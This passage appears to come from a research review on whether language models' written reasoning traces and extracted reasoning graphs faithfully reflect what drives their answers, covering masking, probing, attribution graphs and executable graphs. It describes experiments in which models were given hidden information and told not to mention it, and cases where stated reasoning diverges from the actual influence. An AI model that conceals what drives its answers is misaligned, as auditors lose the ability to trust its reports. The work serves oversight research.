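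The distance between steps affects every method that scores probabilities. Wei and colleagues found that the importance of one part of a trace to another falls steeply over the first few steps and then levels off into a long tail. We would expect this pattern even in text with no argument, because neighboring sentences share a topic and words such as "so", "it" and "that" depend on what came just before. The scores average over all the words in a step, so they mix this ordinary continuity with any reliance on a premise.

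A comparison that controls for distance would be more informative. Suppose a longer version of the lupus trace has two steps that are each ten places before the answer, and the text links only one of them to the answer. If the linked step has the higher score, distance can't be the reason. *ReasoningFlow*'s comparison with the nearest steps shows that distance accounts for most of what masking predicts, but it doesn't compare linked and unlinked steps at the same distance.

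The remaining objection concerns what a change in the text means. In Levy and colleagues' main example, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option is the model's earlier restatement of the problem, which includes the 60 meters, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next step with "So first, maybe I should find ..."

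The model can't have gotten the length of a sprint from "let me break this down". The phrase made the model likely to list the facts one by one, beginning with the sprints. Without it, the model wrote a different sentence next and may have mentioned the 60 meters soon after. The test compares only one step, so a delay counts as a change. In this case, the test seems to have detected what the model would write next, not what information it was using.

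In another question, the model correctly worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Without the first step in the trace, "Okay, let's see," the model skipped this check and went on to state the total. The casual opening may have put the model in a style of writing that includes second thoughts, but no reader would draw an arrow between the two sentences.

AttriCoT has a similar problem because it scores exact words. If step 3 of the lupus trace contains the phrase "rash after sun exposure", the phrase becomes more likely to appear later, since models tend to repeat wording already in the text. Deleting step 3 might then lower the score of a later sentence that repeats the phrase, even if the model would have made the same point in other words.

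Some influences of this kind are more than style, though. Bogdan and colleagues found by resampling that planning and backtracking sentences affected the final answer more than calculations did. If the lupus trace had included "Let me consider other causes" before step 4, that sentence might be the reason the model considered Lyme disease. A graph of entities can't represent that sentence. *ReasoningFlow* can, but its arrows matched the masking scores no better than nearness did.

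### Links that survive these objections

These objections weaken the claim that models ignore the logic of their traces more than they weaken the case against trusting a graph. An auditor who reads an arrow as a fact about the model needs evidence that arrows of that kind predict what happens when someone removes or masks the earlier step. Such predictions from people, an extracted graph and prompted language models have all been poor. Flaws in the tests explain some of these poor results, but the auditor still lacks the evidence.

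The objections also weaken negative results more than positive ones. Because of repetition, finding no effect is only weak evidence that a step was unused. But when removing a step has a large effect, something about that step mattered, and an auditor can narrow down what it was.

Links between distant sentences are the hardest to explain by nearness, as in an example from Bogdan and colleagues. They asked the model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first suggested 20, then proposed at sentence 12 to check this by another method, and got 19. It pointed out the conflict at sentence 43 and explained at sentence 66 that the first answer had wrongly counted a leading zero. The masking scores peaked for the links from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, which a careful reader would also connect.

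This is only one trace, and the researchers could read the text when they picked out the peaks. More broadly, masking and resampling scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for steps fewer than five sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation suggests that both methods detect some real links between steps, but 0.20 is low for an auditor who wants to rely on either method for a particular pair of steps. Some of the correlation may also arise because both scores tend to be higher for nearby steps.

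An auditor with an open model can test a single important link more strictly. For the arrow from step 5 to step 6 in the lupus trace, the auditor could measure only the probability of the word "lupus", which removes most of the effect of wording and grammar. If the trace mentioned the lack of tick exposure more than once, the auditor would change every mention together.

Rewriting step 5 is also better than deleting it, because the text stays natural. The auditor could paraphrase the step, as in "Lyme is improbable, since the patient had no contact with ticks," or reverse its meaning, as in "The patient had several tick bites, so Lyme is likely." For the reversal, the auditor would also change any mention of ticks in the prompt, and would run the reversed prompt without step 5 for comparison. If the paraphrase leaves the probability of "lupus" unchanged, and the reversed step lowers it well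 below what the reversed prompt does alone, then the model's answer depends on the meaning of step 5. Neither the step's nearness to the answer nor a gap in the text can explain that result.

Even this would show only that the model can use step 5 when the step's content is surprising. In the original trace, the model might have answered "lupus" even without writing the step. The auditor would therefore also need to resample from just before step 5. Resampling with and without the doctor's note in the prompt would show whether the note made the model more likely to dismiss Lyme disease.

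## Evidence that models partly follow the written structure

Most arrows did badly when researchers tested them individually. But a graph may be more informative as a whole, if the steps it shows as support account for most of the influence that earlier steps have on later ones. Several groups have measured something close to this by comparing predictions, blocking parts of a trace or looking inside the model.

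### Dividing a model's dependence in two

Liu, Zhang and Lei calculate how well a model predicts each step of its own trace with different amounts of text before it. The model sees the question and all earlier steps, the question and only the step's semantic support (the earlier steps from which a reader could derive it), or the question alone. In each case it also sees the words of the step up to the one it is predicting. The KL divergence between these predictions then gives two quantities:

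D2 = KL(prediction from the support, prediction from no steps)

D1 = KL(prediction from all earlier steps, prediction from the support)

D2 is the dependence on earlier steps that the graph explains, and D1 is the dependence beyond the graph. Both are sums over the words of a step, and the researchers add up the steps to get totals for the trace. The share that the graph fails to explain is the unfaithfulness score:

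unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2)

The score can cover the whole trace or only the final answer. Suppose the answer in the lupus case is a single token, either "lupus" or "Lyme", and its semantic support is steps 3 and 5. The table gives the probability of "lupus" in three invented versions of the case.

| | No doctor's note | Note has some influence | Note nearly settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
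| All earlier steps | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Steps 3 and 5 only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| No steps | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| D1 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0 |
| D2 | 1.363 | 0.026 | 0.0005 |
| **Unfaithfulness** | **2.6%** | **59%** | **0%** |

Without the note, D1 is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037, and D2 is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.363. The graph explains nearly all of the dependence.

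The other two columns show a weakness of the ratio. The note is part of the question, which the model always sees, so neither D1 nor D2 measures reliance on it. If the note alone makes "lupus" fairly likely, the steps affect the answer less. D2 then falls almost to zero and the score rises to 59%, although the dependence beyond the graph is unchanged. If the note alone nearly settles the answer, the score can be a perfect 0%. An auditor should look at the size of D2 as well as the ratio, because a low score with a tiny D2 means that the steps hardly mattered.

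Liu, Zhang and Lei publish the full breakdown for one real problem, which asks for the area enclosed by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. In four steps, the model rearranges the equation, completes the square, finds the radius and computes the area. Each step after the first is supported only by the step before it, and the answer is supported only by the last step.

| Step | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rearrange | 0 | 0 |
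| 2. Complete the square | 0 | 63.6 |
| 3. Find the radius | 3.77 | 25.0 |
| 4. Compute the area | 2.77 | 39.8 |
| Final answer | about 0 | 4.17 |
| **Whole trace** | **6.54** | **133** |

The score is 6.54 / (6.54 + 133), or 4.7%. Some of the zeros follow from the definition. The only step before step 2 is its support, so step 2 has nothing outside the graph to depend on. The final answer has almost no D1 because step 4 already states that the area is 25π and the model only has to copy it. A low score for the answer may often reflect little more than this copying.

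The definition can also raise the score. A step with no semantic support has a D2 of 0, so any influence from earlier steps counts as unfaithful. In the lupus trace, step 4 introduces Lyme disease from general knowledge. If the earlier mention of a rash made the model more likely to bring up Lyme disease, that influence would count against the trace, though most readers would find it natural.

### How much of the dependence the graph explains

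The main results are for Qwen3-30B, an open model not trained to produce long reasoning traces, which wrote its solutions as numbered steps in a fixed format. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, its unfaithfulness score averaged 17.65%, so the graph accounted for about 82% of the measured dependence. The score was 19.69% on Omni-MATH-2, a harder set, and 25.97% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The score on 2WikiMultiHopQA is probably higher partly because many steps take a fact directly from a paragraph and so have no support among earlier steps.

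To test whether the score responds to a hidden influence, the researchers added private information to the prompt and told the model not to mention it. In one condition, they told the model that an expert had confirmed its original answer. In another, they gave it an outline of the subgoals from its original solution.

| Score for | Questions | Original prompt | Concealed answer | Concealed outline |
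|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | MATH | 3.14% | 5.01% | 3.40% |
| | Omni-MATH-2 | 2.93% | 6.21% | 4.04% |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 5.45% | 7.73% | 6.08% |
| Whole trace | MATH | 17.65% | 17.24% | 18.92% |
| | Omni-MATH-2 | 19.69% | 19.61% | 20.51% |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.97% | 24.22% | 32.84% |

As the researchers had predicted, the concealed answer raised the score for the final answer on all three sets, and the outline raised the score for the whole trace. This is evidence that the measure responds to something the text leaves out. The concealed answer also closely matches the doctor's note.

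But the score for the whole trace fell slightly when the prompt contained the concealed answer, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have judged the traces slightly more faithful. The rise at the final answer may also come from a smaller D2, as in the lupus example, but the results for this experiment include only the ratio, which can't confirm this.

The difference is too small to identify individual traces. The standard error of the 5.01% figure is 0.34 points. Even if the researchers scored only 500 of the 2,500 sampled problems, this implies that single-trace scores typically vary by more than seven points, while the concealed answer moved the average by less than two. When the model wrote without the fixed format, the shift was larger, from 9.18% to 18.47%. For Ministral-3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the shift was smaller, from 13.92% to 14.99%.

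The score is only weakly related to whether an answer is right, which is unsurprising because a model can faithfully follow a bad argument. Liu, Zhang and Lei measure the relationship with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a wrong answer has a higher score than a right one, minus the chance that it has a lower score. For the final answer, delta was −0.12 on both mathematics sets and 0.25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For the whole trace, the signs were reversed, with deltas of 0.19 and 0.15 on the mathematics sets and −0.18 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

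However, the D1 score for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty across models and question sets, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Part of this correlation is probably built into the measure. If the model is almost certain of its answer both with all the steps and with only the support, the two predictions are nearly identical, so D1 must be small.

The researchers also removed every off-path step and had the models produce the answer again. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set. The largest change was a 3.3-point drop, for Qwen3-4B on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This is consistent with the graph correctly identifying text the answer does not need. However, the models could still work out the answer afresh from the question, and the researchers do not report how accuracy changed when they removed the same amount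 of text marked as necessary in the graph.

### Training for faithfulness

Auditors might be able to ask developers to train models on the graph if such training made models follow it more closely. Liu, Zhang and Lei started from a common method in which a model attempts many problems and then trains on its own correct solutions. They added a reward, with a weight of 0.5% or less, for assigning a high probability to each step when the model is given only that step's support.

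The faithfulness version of the training was only slightly better than the ordinary method. On MATH, where lower scores are better, Qwen3-4B scored 17.26% before training, 19.77% after the ordinary method and 19.66% after the faithfulness version. Both kinds of training therefore made the model worse, and the 0.11-point difference between them could easily be chance, since the standard errors were about 0.6 points. For Qwen3-30B, the scores were 19.26%, 19.35% and 18.90%, in the same order. Ministral-3-3B improved a lot on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 27.37% to 21.71%, but ordinary training alone brought it to 22.00%.

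Also removing off-path steps from the training solutions gave Qwen3-4B a score of 18.25% on MATH, still higher than before training. A lower learning rate reduced this to 16.92%, within the margin of error of its original score. None of these changes harmed accuracy, so trying the method carries little risk, but the researchers call the faithfulness improvements "relatively modest".

### Blocking the mathematics in a trace

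Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) tested graphs on a larger scale in *KisMATH*. They collected 1,671 mathematics problems, had OpenAI's o3 solve them, and kept only correct solutions. A program then extracted a graph from each solution, with mathematical expressions as the nodes. It started from the answer and searched backward for expressions that were identical or shared a component, as "4" and "4 + 5" do. It repeated the search from each match until it reached expressions in the question, then reversed the arrows so that they pointed toward the answer.

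The researchers call these graphs causal, but they draw the arrows entirely by matching text. The matching rule is also loose, since two expressions may match just because both contain a 2. On problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the graphs averaged 51 nodes and 567 arrows, or about 11 arrows per node. Graphs this dense give little information about which expressions an inference used.

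Saha and colleagues gave the solutions to 15 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They blocked attention to every expression in the graph that came from the solution and measured the entropy of the answer's first token, which is higher when the model is less certain. Entropy rose for every model. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.02 to 3.92 for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, it rose from 0.09 to 0.35 for the Llama model and from 0.04 to 1.77 for the DeepSeek model.

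Blocking a large part of any solution might make a model less certain, so it is more useful to compare blocking the expressions with blocking everything else. On GSM8K, blocking the expressions changed the first token of the answer in 70.9% of cases on average, while blocking the other text changed it in 10.3%. On MATH500 (a sample of 500 MATH problems) and AIME, the difference was small and in most cases not statistically significant. Saha and colleagues suggest that in harder problems the words around the mathematics carry part of the reasoning. This seems right, since a phrase like "Since x is positive" can rule out a solution without containing any number that matches the answer.

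Even the GSM8K result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model copies the answer from the end of the solution. The search starts from expressions that match the answer, so the graph includes the answer wherever the solution states it. Blocking the graph therefore stops the model from copying the answer, while blocking only the words still lets the model copy it. A fairer test would block the intermediate steps and the stated answer separately.

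Saha and colleagues also used the graphs to test whether models favor the routes from question to answer. They multiplied the probabilities that the model assigned to the expressions along a path, then compared the product with those of random paths. Each random path had the same number of tokens, drawn from the same solution but outside the graph. For nearly every model and set of problems, a large share of the graph paths had a higher probability than every random path.

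This control accounts for the length of the text but not its kind. The number after "16 × 4 =" is easier to predict than many ordinary words, which could have been different. The calculation also ignores the graph's arrows, because the probability of each expression depends on all the text before it, whether or not the graph links them. We would expect high probabilities if the models understood the mathematics, but high probabilities do not show that the models represent anything like these graphs.

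All 15 models read solutions written by o3, so the experiments are good evidence that a model can use the mathematics in a trace it is given, at least on easier problems. They are much weaker evidence about how a model uses its own trace, which may include phrasing and skipped steps that suit that model.

### Reading graph structure from hidden states

A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict a property from a model's hidden states. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover the structure of proofs, represented as DAGs (directed graphs without loops). Their main test was ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles with facts such as "Fiona is cold" and rules such as "If someone is cold then they are green." The model must decide whether another statement, such as "Fiona is nice", is true. Each puzzle comes with a correct proof, which the researchers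 turned into a graph.

For each statement in the proof, they showed the model the puzzle followed by only that statement. One probe used the hidden states for the statement to predict how far along the proof it came. Two others compared pairs of statements, one predicting how many steps apart they were and the other whether an arrow joined them directly. Each probe was limited to a single linear formula so that it could do little reasoning itself.

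In Qwen3-14B, all three predictions were best at around layer 25, in the middle part of the network. Probes did much worse when the model saw the statement without the puzzle, and worse still when they used a word count instead of the hidden states. Shuffling the correct labels during training reduced performance to almost nothing. The results therefore do not come from the wording of the statements alone or from the probes memorizing labels. Larger Qwen3 models gave better results, and the general pattern also held for mathematics word problems and for models from other developers.

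A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. The puzzle contains everything needed to work out the proof, so a probe may recover parts of the graph from hidden states that represent the facts and rules well, even if the model reaches its answer another way. The graphs also describe correct proofs rather than the model's own traces. If a model wrote a bad argument while its hidden states contained the structure of a good one, the probe would show a good match, even though an auditor would want to know that the written argument differed.

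Zhong and colleagues tracked the hidden states while models wrote their own traces. For Qwen3-14B, the probes recovered more and more of the correct graph during attempts that ended in the right answer, but little more during attempts that failed. Probes could therefore help warn of failure if they also worked on problems without a known proof.

For more causal evidence, the researchers changed the hidden states of Qwen3-4B. After the model had written 384 tokens, they found where it had mentioned statements from the proof and shifted the hidden states there to bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. The shift was at most 0.1% of the size of the hidden states. The model then continued writing, and in some runs the researchers made further changes at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They did three runs on each of 121 puzzles that the model had first answered wrongly and 121 that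 it had answered correctly.

| Changes made | Right, of 363 runs on puzzles first answered wrongly | Right, of 363 runs on puzzles first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 332 |
| At 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| At 384 and 1,024 | 71 | 336 |
| At 384, 1,024 and 2,048 | 73 | 334 |

Success on the failed puzzles rose from 13% to 20% with all three changes. Zhong and colleagues accurately describe this as a 55% increase, but the starting rate was low, and about four in five runs still failed. Chance could explain the gain of 16 runs from a single change, but the gain from all three is harder to attribute to chance.

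The experiment compared the shift only with leaving the model unchanged. A random shift of the same size would have been a better control, because each puzzle's answer is either true or false, so anything that makes a model abandon a wrong answer makes it right. The stable results on the other puzzles are evidence, though not decisive, that the improvement didn't come from disruption alone. A model may be more easily swayed on puzzles it gets wrong, so a random shift might also help on those and have little effect on the rest.

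Another problem is that the researchers computed the shift from the correct proof, so the shift may have given the model a hint about which statements lead to the conclusion. The experiment suggests that the directions the probes found can affect what the model writes, but it does not show that the model was already using them. An auditor of a new medical case would also have no correct proof from which to compute the shift.

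### Graphs of internal computation

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues built the graph from Llama 3.1 8B's calculations instead of its text in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025; ICLR 2026). Each layer of the model contains a component called an MLP, whose activity is hard to interpret because many numbers change at once. The researchers replaced each MLP with a *transcoder*, which is trained to produce nearly the same outputs from the same inputs while keeping only a few internal features active at a time. Some of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as multiplication.

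For each step in a trace, they then worked backward from the model's output to calculate how much each active feature and earlier token had contributed. This produced an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs, and whose arrows are contributions. They kept the parts of the graph that accounted for most of the influence on the output, typically 80%, and summarized each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

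The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Attribution graph | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or hidden states without building a graph. The classifier improved substantially on them, but it is still far from reliable on word problems. To catch 95% of the incorrect steps on GSM8K, it would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. It also transferred badly between tasks. When trained only on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best simpler method, and when trained only on GSM8K, it did worse than guessing on true-or-false expressions. A classifier trained on all three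 tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, so poor transfer is less of a problem if an auditor has examples of labeled errors from the task being audited.

The shape of the graphs mattered least. For arithmetic, leaving out the statistics about connections lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out those about the strength of individual features lowered it to 88.3%. Much of the signal thus comes from which features are active and how strongly, and less from how they are connected.

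Unlike a text graph, an attribution graph can point to a possible cause of a mistake inside the model. In one example, the model was asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying too early. Checking the order of operations in a text graph would reveal the mistake, but the attribution graph also showed a possible cause, an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They also corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. These two corrections do not establish a general method of repair, but each directly tested a cause, which cannot be done by reading the text alone.

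An attribution graph could help in the lupus case because its nodes include tokens from the prompt. A graph for the word "lupus" could in principle show a contribution from the doctor's note, even though the trace never mentions the note. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Their classifier predicts whether a step is correct, so its success doesn't establish that the text matches the computation.

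The method requires far more access than reading a trace does. An auditor needs the model's parameters, its internal activity as it writes each step, a transcoder for every layer and enough computing power to train the transcoders. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too many resources for routine checking. An outsider could not apply it to the leading closed models. Even with full access, the graph describes a version of the model in which transcoders have replaced the original parts, so it is accurate only to the extent that the transcoders imitate those parts well.

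The researchers also avoided reasoning models, because searching and backtracking make the computation harder to follow. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines one such model, using an attribution graph for a single word, the "Wait" with which the model interrupted its solution to a number problem. The largest contributions came from features that promote words associated with backtracking. This explains how the model produced the word, but not what error, if any, it had detected.

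*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal computation with its written trace. To save computing power, the method traces the computation for only a few tokens in each sentence, those that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. One graph represents each sentence by this internal computation, and another represents it by the model's average hidden state. A greater distance between the two graphs is taken to indicate a less faithful trace. Shen and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets.

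The external graph and the graph it is compared with both link each sentence to the next and link sentences whose representations are similar. These links don't show that one sentence is a reason for another. A large distance between the graphs might help an auditor identify which traces to distrust, but it couldn't show whether the arrow from step 5 to step 6 in the lupus trace describes the model's reasoning. The datasets' labels are also based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so a high score means agreement with those signs.

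### Good in total, poor link by link

Liu, Zhang and Lei's graphs accounted for about 80% of a model's dependence on earlier steps in mathematics. But when Lee and colleagues used masking scores to predict the arrows in their *ReasoningFlow* graphs, the scores did no better than a rule that linked each step to its nearest neighbors. Both results can be true because they measure different things. D2 measures what the whole support set adds when the model has no other steps, whereas a masking score measures what the model loses when one step is masked and the others remain.

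Repetition is enough to separate the two. Suppose the lupus trace has an extra sentence just before the answer, "As noted, the rash fits lupus." The extractor still gives steps 3 and 5 as the support for the answer, and the model assigns these probabilities to "lupus":

| Text available | Probability of "lupus" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 |
| Everything except step 3 | 0.84 |
| Everything except the extra sentence | 0.80 |
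| Steps 3 and 5 only | 0.80 |
| No steps | 0.10 |

D1 is 0.008 and D2 is 1.363, so the graph explains more than 99% of the dependence. But masking ranks the extra sentence, which has no arrow, far above step 3, which has one. Masking the extra sentence produces a divergence of 0.008, about 22 times the 0.0004 produced by masking step 3.

Totals can also hide bad links because they give more weight to some steps than to others, whereas a ranking of links treats them all equally. In the circle problem, completing the square contributed almost half of the D2 for the whole trace. A graph that gets a few such steps right can explain most of the dependence even if many of its smaller links are wrong.

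The type of model is probably not the main reason for the contrast between the studies. Lee and colleagues tested a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, but they found the same mismatch in Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model like the ones Liu, Zhang and Lei tested. The subject doesn't explain the contrast either, since both groups used mathematics, and the unfaithfulness score rose only two points from MATH to the harder Omni-MATH-2.

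The size and layout of the steps matter more. Liu, Zhang and Lei's models wrote a few large steps with clearly labeled results, whereas QwQ-32B's traces had hundreds of short ones. When Qwen3-30B chose its own layout on MATH, its unfaithfulness score rose from 17.65% to 27.84%. Its solutions were still fairly short, averaging about 620 tokens. The score might well be higher for a rambling trace of 10,000 tokens, but nobody has measured it.

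The nearness of steps to each other may instead explain both results. In the circle problem, each step's only support is the step just before it, so the extracted graph is the same as the one the nearest-neighbor rule produces. If this is common, a graph could explain 80% of the dependence without adding any information beyond the order of the steps.

One of Liu, Zhang and Lei's experiments indirectly tests the nearness explanation. They rearranged the steps while keeping every step after its support, then ranked the original order against the alternatives from 0 (least unfaithful) to 1 (most unfaithful). Writers tend to put a conclusion soon after its reasons, so if nearness explained everything, the original order should usually rank close to 0. Its average rank for Qwen3-30B was 0.45 on MATH, 0.36 on Omni-MATH-2 and 0.52 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This is some evidence against the simplest version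 of the nearness explanation, although the researchers do not report how far the rearrangements moved steps from their support.

An easy, direct test would be to replace each step's semantic support with the same number of immediately preceding steps and recalculate D1 and D2. If the extracted graph had a clearly lower unfaithfulness score than this replacement, its arrows would contain information about the model beyond how close the steps are to each other. The test should exclude steps where the two sets are identical, and score the final answer separately, because a model can often copy it from the last step.

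Until someone runs that test, an auditor with an open model can at least check individual traces. In the lupus case, the auditor would compare the probability of "lupus" given the full trace, only steps 3 and 5, and no steps. If steps 3 and 5 raise the probability almost as much as the full trace does, they are enough to produce the model's answer, regardless of which one matters more. If "lupus" is just as likely with no steps as with the full trace, the auditor should rerun the question without the doctor's note.

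## Models that write or execute their own reasoning graph

An auditor who extracts a graph from a finished trace still has to find out whether the model relied on that graph. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by making the structure part of the reasoning. The strictest way to do this is symbolic execution, in which software runs what the model wrote.

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues proposed an early version of this approach in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In their system, a language model translates a question into smaller questions, each with code in a language such as Python, and an interpreter or solver then computes the answer. They presented this chain of questions and code as a faithful explanation of the answer because the answer comes from running it. They also acknowledged that nobody can see why the model translated the question into that particular code.

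### A graph that a program runs

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write a graph of calculations instead of a trace. Each node is either a constant, such as a number from the question, or an operation that lists the nodes it takes as inputs. If the question is how many unbroken eggs a shop has after it receives three boxes of 12 and breaks four eggs, the graph has the constants 3, 12 and 4, a multiplication and a subtraction. A program works through the nodes in order and returns the value of the last one, 32.

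In training, the model first learns the graph format from examples. For arithmetic, GPT-4o wrote the example graphs, and the researchers ran each one to check its answer. The model then makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. In arithmetic, a valid format earns 2 points and an exactly right answer earns 3, with partial credit for answers within 20% of the right one. The graph also earns a point for each value it shares with the reference graph, to discourage shortcuts.

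The researchers tested four small models with 2 billion to 4 billion parameters. The table gives average success rates:

| Problems | Text, trained on worked solutions | Text, rewarded for right answers | Graph, trained on examples | Graph, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (school mathematics, altered) | 24% | 8% | 33% | 35% |
| iGSM (generated arithmetic) | 49% | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 40% | 61% | 14% | 19% |
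| Entailment (science proofs) | 4% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 48% | 10% | 48% | 61% |

The result for iGSM is the clearest success. On the two sets of proofs, an attempt counts only if the whole proof matches the reference, which puts a model rewarded only for its answers at a disadvantage. GSM8k+ also favors the graph models. Each problem gives the four arithmetic symbols new meanings, so "+" might mean "add, then subtract 2". The program applies these rules for the graph models, while the other models have to do the arithmetic themselves.

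On MATH, models did far worse when they wrote graphs than when they wrote text. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many of these problems before and could recall solutions in ordinary language. That may be part of the reason, but a model that writes only a graph also has nowhere to try an approach and abandon it, which probably matters more on hard problems.

Graphs can be much shorter than free text. On iGSM, Qwen3-4B averaged 233 tokens when trained with graph rewards and 1,423 when trained to reason in free text with rewards only for correct answers. But after training on worked solutions, it averaged 112 tokens with almost the same accuracy (65%, against 66% for graphs).

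### What running the graph guarantees

Running a graph secures only one of the premises an auditor might want:

| Premise | Does running the graph secure it? |
|---|---|
| The answer follows from the graph | Yes, if the program is correct and the user receives its output unchanged |
| The steps do real work | No, because a model could write 32 + 0 |
| The graph is right about the problem | No, because the program will also run a graph with wrong numbers |
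| The graph shows why the model chose these steps | No, because the program never sees how the model chose them |

Senatorov and colleagues partly address the second premise. In their arithmetic training graphs, the last node must be an operation, so no example simply states the answer. A graph that computes 32 + 0 when the answer is 32 would still meet this rule. The reward for matching the reference should discourage such graphs, but in the one test of its effect, it made no clear difference to accuracy (43.9% with it and 44.0% without).

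The last premise matters most for model faithfulness. Suppose a model turns the lupus case into a program that calculates odds. The model sets the starting odds of lupus against Lyme disease at 0.5, then multiplies them by 5 for the rash and by 1.5 for the lack of tick exposure. The program computes 0.5 × 5 × 1.5 = 3.75 and returns "lupus" because the result is above 1. If an auditor deletes the factor for the rash, the result drops to 0.75 and the program returns "Lyme disease", so the answer depends on the rash.

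But suppose the model had settled on lupus when it read the referring doctor's note, and picked 5 and 1.5 because they lead to that diagnosis. Without the note, it would have written 1.5 and 1.2, which give 0.9 and a diagnosis of Lyme disease. The graph fully shows how the program got from the numbers to the answer, but not why the model chose them. A hidden trace might contain the reason, but an outside auditor couldn't read it.

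Execution does make this influence easier to measure. The auditor can have the model write the graph many times with and without the note, then compare the factors it assigns to the rash. A shift from 1.5 to 5 is easier to detect and interpret than a change in a paragraph's tone.

### When nothing runs the graph

In other systems, the model writes a graph and then states the answer itself. *From Chains to Graphs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Self-Graph Reasoning, in which the graph is a list of links from one reasoning step to another. The researchers trained LLaMA-3.3-70B on about 10,000 reasoning graphs from GPT-4o. Its average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 43.3% to 61.0%, and its accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 63.6% to 78.8%.

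They describe the graph as constraining the answer to follow from earlier steps, but no mechanism enforces this. The model still sees the question when it writes the answer, so it could draw every arrow toward Lyme disease and then write "lupus". Like the paths that VeriLLMed elicits, the graph is text that the model can ignore. Keeping only training graphs that led to right answers doesn't solve this, because a model can reach a right answer without using its graph. The gain in accuracy shows that training on graphs helped, but not that the model's answers depend on the graphs it writes.

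Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested such dependence directly. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision. In one, the model marks the items of a chemistry grading rubric true or false and then gives the score. The researchers flipped some of the items and asked for the score again. They calculated two rates:

- *Consistency* is how often the model's decision matches what the rule gives for its own structure.
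- *Strong faithfulness* is how often the decision matches both before and after the edit.

Across 12 open models, strong faithfulness was about 18 to 24 percentage points below consistency on three of the four tasks. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on a task that required tracing a short program line by line and predicting its output. The model's prediction matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the output from the program without using the edited trace.

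A model can sometimes reasonably keep its old answer, because an edited structure may contradict the question. But corrections had less effect than edits that introduced errors, so a doctor who corrects the model's checklist may not fix its diagnosis.

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule, and most of the gaps shrank to under 3 points. So part of the original problem was that models had trouble applying the rule themselves. The tool also makes the test much easier to pass, because the model only has to copy the edited structure.

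Senatorov and colleagues used the same test on models that wrote an answer after their graph. Graph rewards raised strong faithfulness from 21% to 40% on MATH, from 44% to 48% on iGSM and from 49% to 52% on ProofWriter. In this experiment, training also rewarded the models when their stated answer matched the graph's result, so it partly targeted what the test measures. Some of the published rates also appear inconsistent. For Llama 3.2 on iGSM, the answer matched the graph in 97.7% of cases before the edit and 65.7% after it, so at least 63% should have matched both times. The reported figure is 50.3%, possibly because the rates cover different sets of problems.

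On GSM8k+, strong faithfulness was zero for all four models. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result under the altered arithmetic 44% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time. 42% of its stated answers matched the correct answers to the original problems. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model recalled memorized answers and ignored its graph.

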